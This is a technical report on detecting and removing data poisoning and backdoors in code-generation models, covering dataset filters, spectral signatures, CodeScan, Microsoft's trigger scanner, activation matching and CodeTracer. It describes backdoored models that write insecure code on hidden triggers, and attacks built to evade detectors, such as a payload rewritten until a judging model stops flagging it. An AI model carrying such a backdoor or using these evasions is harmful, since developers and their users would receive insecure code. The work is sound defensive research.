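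Removing near-duplicates also hinders a simple kind of poisoning. If an attacker publishes a hundred slightly different copies of one poisoned file, probably only one survives. But BigCode kept the copy from the repository with the most stars and forks, and attackers can buy stars, so a doctored copy of a well-known file could displace the original. Hugging Face's 2026 successor, *The Stack v3*, also ranks copies by stars first and uses repository age only to break ties.

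BigCode then removed files that looked like data, generated code or other poor training material. Fifteen volunteers looked through examples of about 1,000 file types and excluded 130. Finally, BigCode scanned for malware and removed code whose owners had asked to be left out.

| Step | What it looks at | Recorded effect |
|---|---|---|
| Near-deduplication | Overlap between files | 67.5 terabytes fell to 32.1 |
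| Quality filters and deliberate cuts to some languages | Format, size and language | In 32 popular languages, 784 million files fell to 528 million |
| Malware scan | Patterns from known malware | 59,442 of 654 million files removed |
| Owners' requests | Who owns the repository | 22,066 files removed |

The drop in the second row is a poor measure of quality, because about 94% of the lost files were in Java, JavaScript, HTML and CSS, which the team deliberately cut back. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that the makers of the third version found a bug in the second version's deduplication that had made it discard too many files.

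BigCode filtered by human review in only one part of the dataset. It collected about 300 million pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code, and dropped those that nobody had approved or merged. After this and several other filters, including a length limit, 3.3 million remained. An approval shows that someone at least had the chance to object, though an attacker who owns a repository can approve their own changes.

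### What the malware scan could find

The Stack v2 team scanned the code with ClamAV, a free malware scanner, and added signatures (patterns taken from known malicious files) from another supplier. To limit false alarms, it left out signatures that the supplier considered unreliable. The scan removed about one file in 11,000.

Most of the detections look like old web and office malware. The most common signature was for malicious Visual Basic scripts, and two of the ten most common were for spam. Plain text, HTML and JavaScript had the most flagged files. Python, Java and C weren't in the top ten, so each had at most 547.

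A scan like this can find a copy of a known virus in a repository, but not new malware that has no signature. It also isn't designed to find insecure code. A Python file that uses a weak encryption mode is not malware, and it does no harm until a programmer uses the code. The scan also doesn't check what a model would learn from many files together, such as a link between a rare cue and a particular flaw.

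Lozhkov and colleagues scanned the source code, pull requests, notebooks and issue reports in the training data, but not the documentation, Stack Overflow answers, Wikipedia, scientific papers or several small sets of problems and solutions. For the largest model, the unscanned sources came to about 68 billion of 913 billion tokens, or 7.5%. Of these sources, Stack Overflow matters most because anyone can post code there.

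BigCode warns on the description page that the dataset could contain malicious code, so an organisation that downloads it should run its own security checks. A malware scan is worthwhile because it takes few resources and removes very little good code, but a clean result only rules out known malware.

### Measurable signs of obscure code

Obscure code can hide a payload from people who review training files. If a model learns to write such code, its suggestions also become harder to review. Needless indirection, such as a chain of functions that only call one another, is hard to tell apart from clumsy design, but other signs of obscure code are easier for a program to measure.

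| Sign | Possible measure | Legitimate code that also shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Long encoded strings | Length of the longest encoded string; share of the file that is encoded | Embedded images, certificates, test data for encryption |
| Code built and executed at run time | Number of places where a program assembles text and runs it as code | Template engines, plug-in systems, code generators |
| Invisible or look-alike characters | Characters that change the display order or have no visible shape; names that mix alphabets | Text in Arabic or Hebrew, some emoji, formulas with Greek letters |
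| Minified files, with spaces removed and names shortened | Average and longest line | Published JavaScript libraries, data tables |

Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson described the character problem in *Trojan Source* (2021). Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, and special control characters tell an editor where the text changes direction. Boucher and Anderson showed that these characters can make source code appear in a different order from the one the compiler reads, so a reviewer may approve code that runs differently from how it looks. Letters from different alphabets can cause similar trouble, because two different function names may look identical on the screen. A program can tell the names apart because it reads the character codes.

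BigCode's quality filters cover two of the four signs. For most languages, the team removed files with an average line length above 100 characters or any line above 1,000. It also removed any file that had an encoded string longer than 1,024 characters or was more than half encoded text. These limits are meant to keep out data files, but a harmful command can be much shorter, so a security check needs a lower limit and will flag more harmless files. Lozhkov and colleagues list no filter for code that a program builds and runs, or for invisible characters.

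Between deduplication and the finished training set, the number of Python files fell by only 1.3%, but their total size fell by 18%, because the filters mostly removed large files. Some companies would also lose more than others. A company that makes encryption software would lose much of its test data, and one with customers in the Middle East would lose translated screens and messages.

A sensible rule is to hold back flagged files until a reviewer understands them. Minified libraries don't need review, because the organisation can train on the original readable source instead. The rule should be strictest for names that mix alphabets within one word, since programmers rarely have a good reason to use them.

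None of these checks detects poison written in plain, readable code, such as an insecure setting. Most of the payloads in the code-completion experiments were also readable.

### Finding files that a model treats differently

Another group of methods needs no description of the bad code. These methods look for training files that stand out in a model's internal representation. One of the most widely used is the spectral signature, which comes from image recognition. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, describe the procedure:

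1. Train a model on the suspect data. For each file $x_j$, take the vector $R(x_j)$, the list of numbers with which the model represents the file.
2. Compute the average vector $\bar{R}$ and subtract it from every file's vector.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which the resulting vectors vary most.
4. Give each file a score for how far it lies from the average in that direction:

$$\tau_j = \big((R(x_j) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

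5. Remove the files with the highest scores, usually 1.5 times as many as the defender believes are poisoned.

The idea is that poisoned files share a trigger, which pushes their vectors the same way. A simple calculation shows why this works badly when there are few of them. Suppose a share $p$ of the files is poisoned and the trigger shifts their vectors by a distance $\Delta$. The shift adds $p(1-p)\Delta^2$ to the variance in that direction. To match a harmless direction with standard deviation $\sigma$, such as one that reflects file length, the shift must be about

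$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

This is 3.3 standard deviations if 10% of the files are poisoned, 10 if 1% are, and 63 if 20 of 80,020 are. With so few poisoned files, the direction of greatest variation will probably be unrelated to the attack.

The usual remedy for code models is to use the ten strongest directions instead of one. Le and colleagues tested how much such settings matter. They trained CodeBERT to summarise Python functions and planted a backdoor that made it output a fixed, reassuring sentence. They tried three kinds of trigger, poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the data, and applied 28 versions of the defence to each combination. After each cleaning, they retrained the model and measured the attack's success rate again. Without a defence, every attack had a 100% success rate.

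At a 1% poisoning rate, the usual setting stopped all three attacks. At 5%, two attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time under that setting, but the best settings reduced this to 28% for one and 4% for the other. At 10%, one attack succeeded 99% of the time even under the best setting. Le and colleagues call the usual setting suboptimal in six of the nine cases, although the attack success rates they list are lower under the best setting in only five.

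The number of directions made the clearest difference at a 1% poisoning rate. With ten or more directions, the attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time on average, compared with 97.8% with one to three. This fits the calculation, since a weak signal is unlikely to appear in the strongest few directions. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions did slightly better, but the difference was well within the statistical uncertainty. A defender who expects a handful of planted files should therefore use many directions.

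These results are hard to apply to a real dataset because Le and colleagues chose the best setting for each attack after measuring which one worked, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do that. They suggest comparing settings by the share of the remaining files that are clean, which predicted the outcome better than the share of poison caught, but this also requires knowing which files are poisoned. An organisation could plant harmless marked examples in a copy of its data and tune the method on those, though a real attack might look different.

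The defence also removed many clean files. The versions tested removed 10% or 15% of all files, so at 1% poison at least nine out of ten removed files were clean. Even 1% is a high poisoning rate, since it means about 800 poisoned files in a set of 80,020, 40 times as many as in the example of 20.

Le and colleagues also ran a small test on a newer model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, at a 1% poisoning rate. Using 50 directions instead of ten halved the success rate of two attacks, from 25% to 12.5% and from 100% to 50%. The third attack still succeeded every time, although less than 0.1% of the remaining files were poisoned. All the rates are multiples of 12.5%, so they are probably based on very few test cases.

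### Triggers made of ordinary code

Some filters measure how predictable a file's tokens are. ONION, a method first developed for ordinary language, removes one word at a time and checks whether the rest becomes easier for a language model to predict. If it does, the word probably didn't belong. In code, this can expose a strange variable name or a pointless statement. Le and colleagues also cite a 2025 filter by Sun, Chen and colleagues that adapts the idea to code. They write that spectral signatures often did better than ONION in earlier comparisons on code.

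However, a trigger need not contain anything out of place. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, from December 2025, tested triggers made by rewriting code in an unusual form with exactly the same effect. The program still compiles and passes its tests, and it contains little that a filter for individual odd words could detect. With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack on CodeBERT succeeded more than 93% of the time on all four main tasks, which included code repair and translation between programming languages.

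The study ran four detection methods on such data. Activation clustering groups files by the activity they cause inside the model. The newer BadActs and DAN compare each file's activity with that of clean examples. The table gives average results at a 10% poisoning rate for CodeT5 and a three-billion-parameter StarCoder model.

| Method | CodeT5: poisoned files caught | CodeT5: clean files flagged | StarCoder: poisoned files caught | StarCoder: clean files flagged |
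|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 16.1% | 23.2% | 48.4% | 26.5% |
| Spectral signature | 19.5% | 4.1% | 30.3% | 3.3% |
| BadActs | 16.9% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| DAN | 21.1% | 3.7% | 3.5% | 4.6% |

In three of the eight tests, the detection method flagged clean files more often than poisoned ones, which is worse than picking files at random. Of the four methods, only the spectral signature did clearly better than chance on both models while flagging less than a fifth of the clean files. Against an older kind of trigger, code that never runs, the four methods caught an average of 52% of the poisoned files with CodeT5 and 62% with StarCoder.

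People did better than most of the software, but not well. Twenty participants with a computing background, in two groups, learned about backdoors and then reviewed sets of 50 code samples, about a quarter of which were poisoned. Each group decided by majority vote. The groups caught 42% and 50% of the samples with meaning-preserving triggers, and more than half of the samples they flagged were clean. Catching one more or one fewer poisoned sample would change these detection rates by about eight percentage points.

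A defender can also rewrite every file to remove any trigger, without first finding the poisoned files. In the study, ten language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, rewrote poisoned code in a standard style. This removed between 48% and 77% of the meaning-preserving triggers, depending on the model, and between 78% and 100% of the older kinds of trigger. Newer models may do better. But rewriting millions of files is expensive, and it wouldn't necessarily remove an insecure payload from the code.

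A fixed style rule uses far fewer resources and can work very well if it happens to cover the trigger. In one test with 5% of the training data poisoned, a rule that covered the trigger cut the attack success rate from 89% to 7%. A rule about a different feature of the code had no effect. A rule that imposed the trigger itself raised the rate to 99%, because every file then contained the trigger. Common style rules are therefore safer than unusual ones.

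### How many files people would have to read

If the automatic checks find nothing, an organisation may want people to read a random sample. Suppose its training set has 80,020 files, 20 of them poisoned, and reviewers read 1,000. Each poisoned file has a chance of about 1,000 in 80,020 of being in the sample. The probability that the sample contains at least one is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1{,}000}{80{,}020}\right)^{20} \approx 22\%$$

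The reviewers will probably find no poisoned files, even if they recognise every one they see. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the sampled share $f$ of the files has to satisfy $(1-f)^{20} = 0.05$. This gives $f \approx 13.9\%$, or about 11,100 files. At two minutes per file, one person would need more than nine working weeks.

If reviewers recognise only half of the poisoned files they read, as the better group did in the December study, their chance of finding at least one in 1,000 files falls to about 12%. They would need to read about 22,300 files for a 95% chance.

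Random review works better against larger attacks. With 160 poisoned files in a set of 80,000, as in the CodeGen experiments, a random sample of 1,000 files has about an 87% chance of including at least one. Finding one poisoned file can be enough to stop such an attack if the organisation knows where each file came from, because it can then remove everything from the same source.

Records of origin can also improve the sample. Suppose the 80,020 files come from 2,000 repositories, and one repository contains the 20 poisoned files and nothing else. A random sample of 2,000 files has a 40% chance of including at least one poisoned file. A sample of one file from each repository is certain to include one, and takes the same work to read. The advantage shrinks if the attacker's repository also contains many good files.

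Even a weak filter can help reviewers decide what to read. At the rates that the spectral signature reached with StarCoder, it would flag about 6 of the 20 poisoned files and 2,600 clean ones. Deleting everything it flagged would leave 14 poisoned files in the training set, possibly enough for the attack. But if reviewers read 1,000 of the flagged files, they would have a 94% chance of reading at least one poisoned file, compared with 22% for a random sample of the whole set. The true figure would probably be lower than 94%, because the study measured those rates at 10% poison and here the share is 0.025%. If the filter flagged only one of the 20 poisoned files and the same number of clean ones, the chance would still be 38%.

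## Scanning a finished model: CodeScan and Microsoft's trigger search

Filters miss some poisoned files, and an organisation that downloads its weights usually has no training data to filter. In both cases, the organisation can still test the finished model, but it needs a scanner that can detect poisoning without being told the trigger. CodeScan, which is designed for code models, searches for the payload, while a scanner from Microsoft searches for the trigger itself.

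### Why the payload is easier to find than the trigger

CodeScan extends an idea from an older scanner called BAIT. Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT* that the defender at first knows neither the trigger nor the response it produces. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can write $32{,}000^7$, or about $3 \times 10^{31}$, different seven-token responses, which is too many to try.

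BAIT avoids most of this search. Poisoned training teaches a model to follow each token of the payload with the next, so a model given the first token will often write the rest even when the trigger is absent. The tester therefore has to try only 32,000 first tokens. BAIT adds each one to 20 harmless prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same tokens every time.

Across 153 models, BAIT scored an average of 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 means that every backdoored model ranks above every clean one. Five older methods averaged 0.61. But the tests mainly used backdoors that always produce the same text, whereas insecure code varies. A poisoned code model may write programs that all contain the same mistake but each open a differently named file. BAIT compares tokens, so it treats these outputs as unrelated and misses the backdoor.

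It also raises false alarms because harmless code is repetitive. For example, a clean model may write the same list of month names after the word "month" in every program.

Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, measured how badly this affects BAIT. They gave BAIT the correct first token for each of 84 poisoned code models, and it recovered the payload from only 36 (42.9%). CodeScan, which they designed as a replacement, recovered it from 82. Yan had earlier led the work on the CodeBreaker attack.

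### How CodeScan works

CodeScan needs no access to the weights or the training data. It sends prompts to the model and examines the answers:

1. The defender names a weakness and supplies 20 clean prompts. Each is a piece of ordinary code that stops just before the programmer would have to choose between a safe and an unsafe way of continuing.
2. CodeScan appends one token from the vocabulary to all 20 prompts, and the model writes up to 60 more tokens for each.
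3. CodeScan turns every line of the outputs into a syntax tree, a diagram of the line's grammatical structure, and replaces variable names, constants and arguments with placeholders. Two lines that open different files now look the same.
4. It compares the outputs line by line and keeps the structures that recur.
5. It puts the details back by taking the most common version of each part. This matters because a single argument can decide whether a line is safe.
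6. A language model judges whether the resulting code contains the named weakness. If it does, CodeScan flags the model as poisoned and reports the code. Otherwise it tries the next token.

To decide whether a structure recurs, CodeScan sorts the outputs into groups with the same structure. Suppose that 12 of the 20 outputs share one structure on their first line and the next most common structure appears four times. CodeScan keeps the group of 12, because it has more than five members and is at least twice as large as the next. If no group leads this clearly, CodeScan calculates the entropy of the group sizes:

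$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of outputs in group $i$, and $K$ is the number of groups. Entropy reaches its maximum, $\log_2 K$, when all groups are equally large. Groups of 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 outputs have 96% of the maximum entropy, which is above the 85% limit, so CodeScan finds no common structure and moves on. Groups of 9, 8, 1, 1 and 1 have 73%, so CodeScan keeps the two largest and compares their next lines.

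The list of month names would also pass this test, so the last step is necessary. Static analysis could do this step for the older attacks, but it misses CodeBreaker's payloads. The team therefore tested language models on 300 samples of code rewritten the way CodeBreaker does it. GPT-4 recognised 12% to 67% of them, depending on the kind of rewriting and on whether the question named the weakness. GPT-5 mini, which CodeScan uses, recognised 95% to 100%.

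An organisation that doesn't want to send code to OpenAI can use a local model as the judge. The team tried a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba, which also led to correct detections, but each check took about three times as long.

### Results on 117 models

Yan and colleagues prepared 28 poisoned and nine clean versions each of CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2, all with seven billion parameters. The poisoning attacks were COVERT, TrojanPuzzle, CodeBreaker and an older method by Schuster and colleagues, each used with and without a trigger. The payloads were cross-site scripting, connections that don't check the other side's security certificate, and services that accept connections on every network interface. Six larger poisoned models, with 14 to 34 billion parameters, brought the total to 117.

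The table covers the smaller models. It counts a poisoned model as a success only if the scanner recovered the right payload.

| Method | Poisoned models, correct payload recovered | Clean models wrongly flagged | Average time on a poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 8 of 84 | 19 of 27 | 4.5 hours |
| BAIT plus a language model as judge | 18 of 84 | 0 of 27 | 5.3 hours |
| Language model alone, reading all outputs | 77 of 84 | 3 of 27 | 2.9 hours |
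| CodeScan | 81 of 84 | 2 of 27 | 58 minutes |

The test conditions favoured the other methods. Every scan stopped after six hours, and the team then supplied the correct first token to any method except CodeScan that hadn't reached it. CodeScan also found all six larger models. The language model alone did almost as well as CodeScan, so the comparison of structures mainly saves time and money.

The team sums up CodeScan's performance as an F1 score of about 0.98. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of flagged cases that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of true cases that the scanner finds:

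$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For cross-site scripting, CodeScan flagged all 30 poisoned models but recovered the wrong payload from two. Precision was therefore 28/30, recall was 1 and F1 was 0.97. F1 for the other two weaknesses was 1.00 and 0.98. These scores cover only the poisoned models, so they don't reflect false alarms on clean ones.

CodeScan's false positive rate on clean models was 7.4%, but the test included only 27 clean models, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 24%. The measured rate would also have been higher if the team had not told the judging model to ignore one common form of the network weakness. That form is widespread in tutorials, and clean models often wrote it.

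The rate applies to a scan for a single weakness. If each scan had an independent 7.4% chance of a false alarm, a clean model scanned for 15 weaknesses would have about a 68% chance of at least one false alarm.

The average time of 58 minutes is also too low for planning. CodeScan stops as soon as it finds a payload, but a clean model contains none, so the scan continues to the end of the vocabulary or the time limit. Most models that an organisation checks will presumably be clean, so it should allow up to six hours for each weakness. Some poisoned models take nearly as long. When the team put all three payloads into one model, CodeScan found the first in three minutes, the second in 3.7 hours and the third in 5.4 hours.

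### What CodeScan can miss

CodeScan finds only the weaknesses that the defender lists. After the team added path traversal and unsafe deserialisation to the list, CodeScan found them in all six models poisoned to produce them. But it would probably have missed AISLE's kernel-specific backdoor, because the backdoor's log message is not a known weakness. None of the tests used outright malware as the payload.

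The prompts also limit the search, because they have to lead the model to write the kind of code in which the weakness can occur. An organisation can take prompts from its own repositories and scan first for the weaknesses that would harm it most. If its developers write only device drivers, for example, it has little reason to spend six hours scanning for web application flaws.

An attacker who knows about CodeScan may plant too few poisoned examples for it to recover the payload. The team tested two versions of the simplest attack, one with a trigger and one without, at nine poisoning rates each. CodeScan recovered the payload even at rates where the attack worked poorly, and at no rate was the attack both reliable and hidden from CodeScan. This is encouraging, but it covers only one model and one weakness. In another test, the team gave one model three differently written payloads for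 the same weakness. CodeScan missed one, although the model produced that payload on only two of 20 prompts, even with five tries at each.

The judging model is easier to fool. The team had GPT-5 rewrite a payload until GPT-5 itself no longer detected the problem. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol identified what the obscure code did but still reported no vulnerability. CodeScan recovered the code when given the correct first token, and the team identified it by reading it. A defender should therefore have a person review any recurring code that is hard to understand, even if the judging model passes it.

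### Microsoft's search for the trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that doesn't require the defender to name a weakness. The scanner needs the model's weights, which an organisation that hosts its own model has. It relies on three signatures of a backdoored model.

One signature is in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. The tokens of a trigger draw heavily on one another, while the tokens of the user's request draw very little on the trigger, so a chart of the attention weights shows two separate triangles. The output also becomes more predictable when the trigger is present.

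Another signature is that backdoored models leak their poisoned training examples. Chat models learn from text in which special markers open the user's turn. When the team gave a poisoned model only these markers, it often produced a complete poisoned example, including the trigger. The team collected 6,120 outputs from 12 poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. These outputs resembled the poisoned training examples more closely than the clean training examples, and covered more of the poisoned ones.

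A backdoor can also respond to an incomplete or altered trigger. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model often reacted to three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that different words could also activate the backdoors it tested, and that their position in the prompt made little difference. A scanner can therefore expose a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger. But further clean training can remove the tolerance for inexact triggers, as it did in Souly and colleagues' Pythia model.

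The search combines these signatures. The scanner first gives the model the opening markers and collects 510 outputs, varying the randomness and other settings. It then groups similar outputs and uses a technique from DNA analysis to find text fragments that appear in at least a third of a group. Finally, it cuts candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens from the fragments in the largest group.

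The scanner puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction. If the candidate has $c$ tokens and the whole input has $N$, the attention part of the score is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(N-c)\,c}\sum_{i=c+1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=1}^{c}\bar{A}_{ij}$$

Here $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the average attention from prompt token $i$ to candidate token $j$. With a candidate of five tokens and a prompt of 20, the formula averages over 100 pairs. A low value means the prompt tokens give the candidate little attention, as they would a real trigger. Two other parts of the score measure how predictable the output becomes and how much it differs from the output without the candidate. The scanner then returns a ranked list of candidates.

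Microsoft tested the scanner on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and reports that it was effective and had a low false positive rate. Some of the backdoors came from full fine-tuning and others from adapters. The scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response, such as an insult. Triggers for insecure code are harder to find because the code varies with the request. The request's tokens still influence the output, so the attention pattern is fainter and the output is less predictable.

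Code models are therefore among the harder cases for the scanner. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports reconstructing a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models with an insecure-code backdoor. Six models are too few to estimate the success rate.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the model learned its backdoor during fine-tuning. A base model that learned one from a few hundred web pages may not leak those pages in the same way. The scanner would presumably need a different starting text for a completion model that has never learned chat markers. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

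### Triggers that are topics or situations

Microsoft's search looks for a trigger that is a piece of text recurring in the leaked outputs. The backdoors triggered by kernel code and by code formatting had no such text.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether a topic-based backdoor also leaks. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer with quotations from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 free samples from the model related to the backdoor, and it was a question about the title of one of the books, which would not have activated the backdoor.

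This tested the scanner's premise, not the complete scanner. The samples were short and all used the same settings, whereas Microsoft's method varies the settings. Even so, a defender who relied on leaked text would have had very little to work with.

Their alternative compares activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. It needs a second, public model that the defender trusts. The defender fine-tunes a copy of this trusted model until its activations match those of the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts rarely come near the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. For any new prompt $x$, the defender then adds up the differences between the two models over all layers $l$:

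$$s(x) = \sum_{l}\big\lVert h_l^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\rVert$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is the list of activations at layer $l$ for the last token of the prompt. A high score suggests that the suspect model does something with this prompt that the copy never learned. Computing the score doesn't require the suspect model to generate any output.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts on many subjects. In the model with the Voldemort backdoor, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although none of its prompts activated the backdoor. Another backdoor activated only when the user both claimed to have a federal government job and asked about policy. Groups related to each condition appeared separately in the top 5%. The method also ranked the one relevant sample second among the 512 free samples.

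The team scored each ranking, with 1 meaning that the most relevant groups were at the top in the right order. Rankings for the eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.91, while random rankings averaged 0.17 to 0.31. The prompts came from a Claude model that was given no information about the triggers, but the team had asked for a few groups close to them, which made the task somewhat easier.

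None of the eight backdoors produced insecure code, and none of the models had more than nine billion parameters. To use the method on a code model, a defender could group prompts by project, library and programming language, but nobody appears to have tested this. The method produces a ranking that a person has to interpret, and each check requires a short fine-tuning run.

The choice of trusted model is a greater difficulty. When the team replaced a trusted Qwen model with a Llama model, the rating for the ten highest-ranked groups fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1. An organisation can often use its base weights as a closely related model, which would be suitable for finding a backdoor added by fine-tuning. But if the base weights already contain the backdoor, both models will probably react to the trigger in the same way, leaving no difference to detect.

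CodeScan also isn't expected to find a trigger that is a meaningless string, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. Microsoft's scanner is better suited to such triggers, so using both makes sense.

Activations can also provide a warning while a model is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple classifiers that detected when test models were about to switch to their hidden behaviour. The classifiers scored above 0.99 on the scale used for BAIT, in some cases without training examples containing the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, in models with one and eight billion parameters. But the researchers already knew the trigger, and it only made the models switch from English to French or German. The features that detected the trigger also didn't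 always control the behaviour, so switching them off would not be a reliable fix.

### What an alarm is worth

Scanner tests usually include many backdoored models, but real downloads probably contain very few, so a larger share of alarms would be false in practice. The following numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows how common backdoored models are.

Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner detects 98% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones. Among 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the scanner flags 98 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 clean models. The probability that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

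$$\frac{98}{98 + 1{,}998} \approx 4.7\%$$

About 5% of the scanner's alarms are correct if its false positive rate is 2%, but only 1.3% would be correct at CodeScan's measured rate of 7.4%.

The result depends heavily on where the model came from. If one in 20 adapters from unknown uploaders had a backdoor, the same scanner would be right about 72% of the time. Checking the source before scanning is therefore worthwhile.

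A scan without an alarm can be much more informative about backdoors like those in the scanner's tests, the only kind to which the 98% detection rate applies. In the first example, the chance that a model has such a backdoor falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 49,000. The chance of another kind of backdoor, such as a weakness that nobody named, may hardly change.

Staff should investigate an alarm before discarding the model. Microsoft's scanner supplies candidate triggers, so staff can run 50 coding prompts with and without the leading candidate and compare the code. CodeScan supplies the suspicious code, so if the base model is known, staff can check whether it produces this code just as often after the same first token. If it does, fine-tuning probably didn't cause the problem, although the code may still be insecure.

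A second scanner can also help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, alarms from both would raise the probability of a backdoor to about 71%. Two scanners that use the same language model as judge are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so the second alarm would raise the probability by less.

At a false positive rate of 2%, an organisation that checks 50 models a year would get about one false alarm, which its staff can examine by hand.

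## Tracing a bad completion and repairing the model: CodeTracer

Scanners look for a backdoor that nobody has seen in use. Once a developer reports a harmful suggestion, the organisation has much more evidence, because it holds the payload and a prompt that produces it. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) present CodeTracer, a tool that uses such a report to find the training files that caused the model to produce the payload.

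### From a reported completion to the files behind it

CodeTracer works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the reported prompt and completion and summarises the unsafe behaviour. The summary names the type of weakness, describes it in general terms, lists other ways of writing the same thing and copies out the harmful lines.
2. A search program compares the harmful lines with every file in the fine-tuning data and keeps the 500 most similar files.
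3. The language model reads each of the 500 files alongside the summary and decides whether the file contains the same unsafe behaviour.

The payload is often only a small part of a poisoned file, so the search program cuts each file into its functions. A small model called UniXcoder turns each function, and the harmful lines from the report, into a list of numbers. The program then compares the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A file's score is the similarity of its closest function:

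$$\mathcal{H}(\hat{c}, d) = \max_{1 \le i \le n} \frac{f(\hat{c}) \cdot f(d_i)}{\lVert f(\hat{c}) \rVert \, \lVert f(d_i) \rVert}$$

Here $\hat{c}$ is the harmful code from the report, $d$ is a training file with functions $d_1$ to $d_n$, and $f$ converts a piece of code into its list of numbers. If a file has three functions with similarities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, its score is the highest of these, 0.9. Averaging them would give 0.47, and the file might then miss the shortlist.

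All three steps contribute to the result. In tests on one weakness, CodeTracer missed 31% to 51% of the poisoned files when it ran without the summary, 40% to 95% when the search compared plain text instead, and 40% to 85% when a clustering program replaced the language model as judge.

### Results with 20 poisoned files

Gao and colleagues followed the design of the CodeBreaker study. They fine-tuned CodeGen on 80,000 clean Python files from GitHub and, for most attacks, 20 poisoned ones. TrojanPuzzle needs several versions of each poisoned file, so they used 140 for that attack. They tested the same three weaknesses as in the CodeScan tests, using unsafe web templates to introduce cross-site scripting. Six of the ten attacks came from the earlier completion studies and two from other work. The team designed the other two to defeat CodeTracer.

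The standard attacks that used 20 poisoned files succeeded on 35% to 89% of the targeted prompts, depending on the attack and the weakness. If an organisation's filters let through 20 poisoned files, it can't assume that the attack will fail.

CodeTracer missed 0% to 3% of the poisoned files in the eight standard attacks, averaged over ten runs. With 20 poisoned files, 3% is less than one file. Ten other tracing methods missed at least 17% and often more than 80%, but most of them were designed for other tasks, such as tracing an answer to documents in the model's input.

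A trace took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33, or less than a tenth of a cent for each of the 500 files. Longer files should cost more. CodeTracer used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by default, but an organisation can avoid sending its training data to a provider by running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on-premises. With that model, CodeTracer missed at most 4% of the poisoned files for the template weakness.

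After the team removed the files that CodeTracer identified, the attacks succeeded on at most 3% of the prompts. Deleting a file doesn't change a model that has already learned from it, so this result implies another training run. The paper doesn't describe that run, so it's unclear whether the team started again from the base weights or continued training the poisoned model.

In a larger test, which covered only the template weakness, the team hid the same number of poisoned files among eight million clean ones, and CodeTracer still missed no more than 2%. The team's own collection held about 1.08 million files, so the rest must have come from elsewhere or been repeats, and the team doesn't say which. The result is encouraging for organisations with large training sets, but it needs confirmation on a set whose origin is clear.

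The length of the shortlist has only a modest effect on how many poisoned files CodeTracer misses. With 250 files instead of 500, it missed 5% to 9% of them. With 5,000 files, it missed 1% to 4%, slightly more than with 500. A longer shortlist contains every file in a shorter one, so the increase probably comes from the judging model, which doesn't always give the same answer.

The two attacks designed to defeat CodeTracer assumed an attacker who knew exactly how it worked. CodeTracer missed 5% of the poisoned files when the attack was designed to keep them off the shortlist, and 2% when it was designed to mislead the judging model. These tests, again, covered only the template weakness.

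### When a trace can go wrong

CodeTracer can't start until somebody recognises a bad suggestion and reports it with the prompt. Recognising one is hard for developers, and most of the programmers in Yan and colleagues' small study accepted insecure code. An attacker can also submit a false report to get good files removed. Gao and colleagues assume honest reports in their tests and recommend that a person briefly review each one in practice.

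They also assume that the base weights are clean. If the backdoor is in the base weights, CodeTracer will still shortlist 500 files, and the judge may flag some that happen to contain the same mistake. The organisation would then delete harmless files and keep the backdoor.

Staff can check for this before they run a trace because, unlike a scanner, they have the reported prompt, which presumably contains the trigger even if nobody knows which part it is. They can give the prompt to the base model and the fine-tuned model 50 times each. If both write the payload about equally often, the fine-tuning data are probably not to blame.

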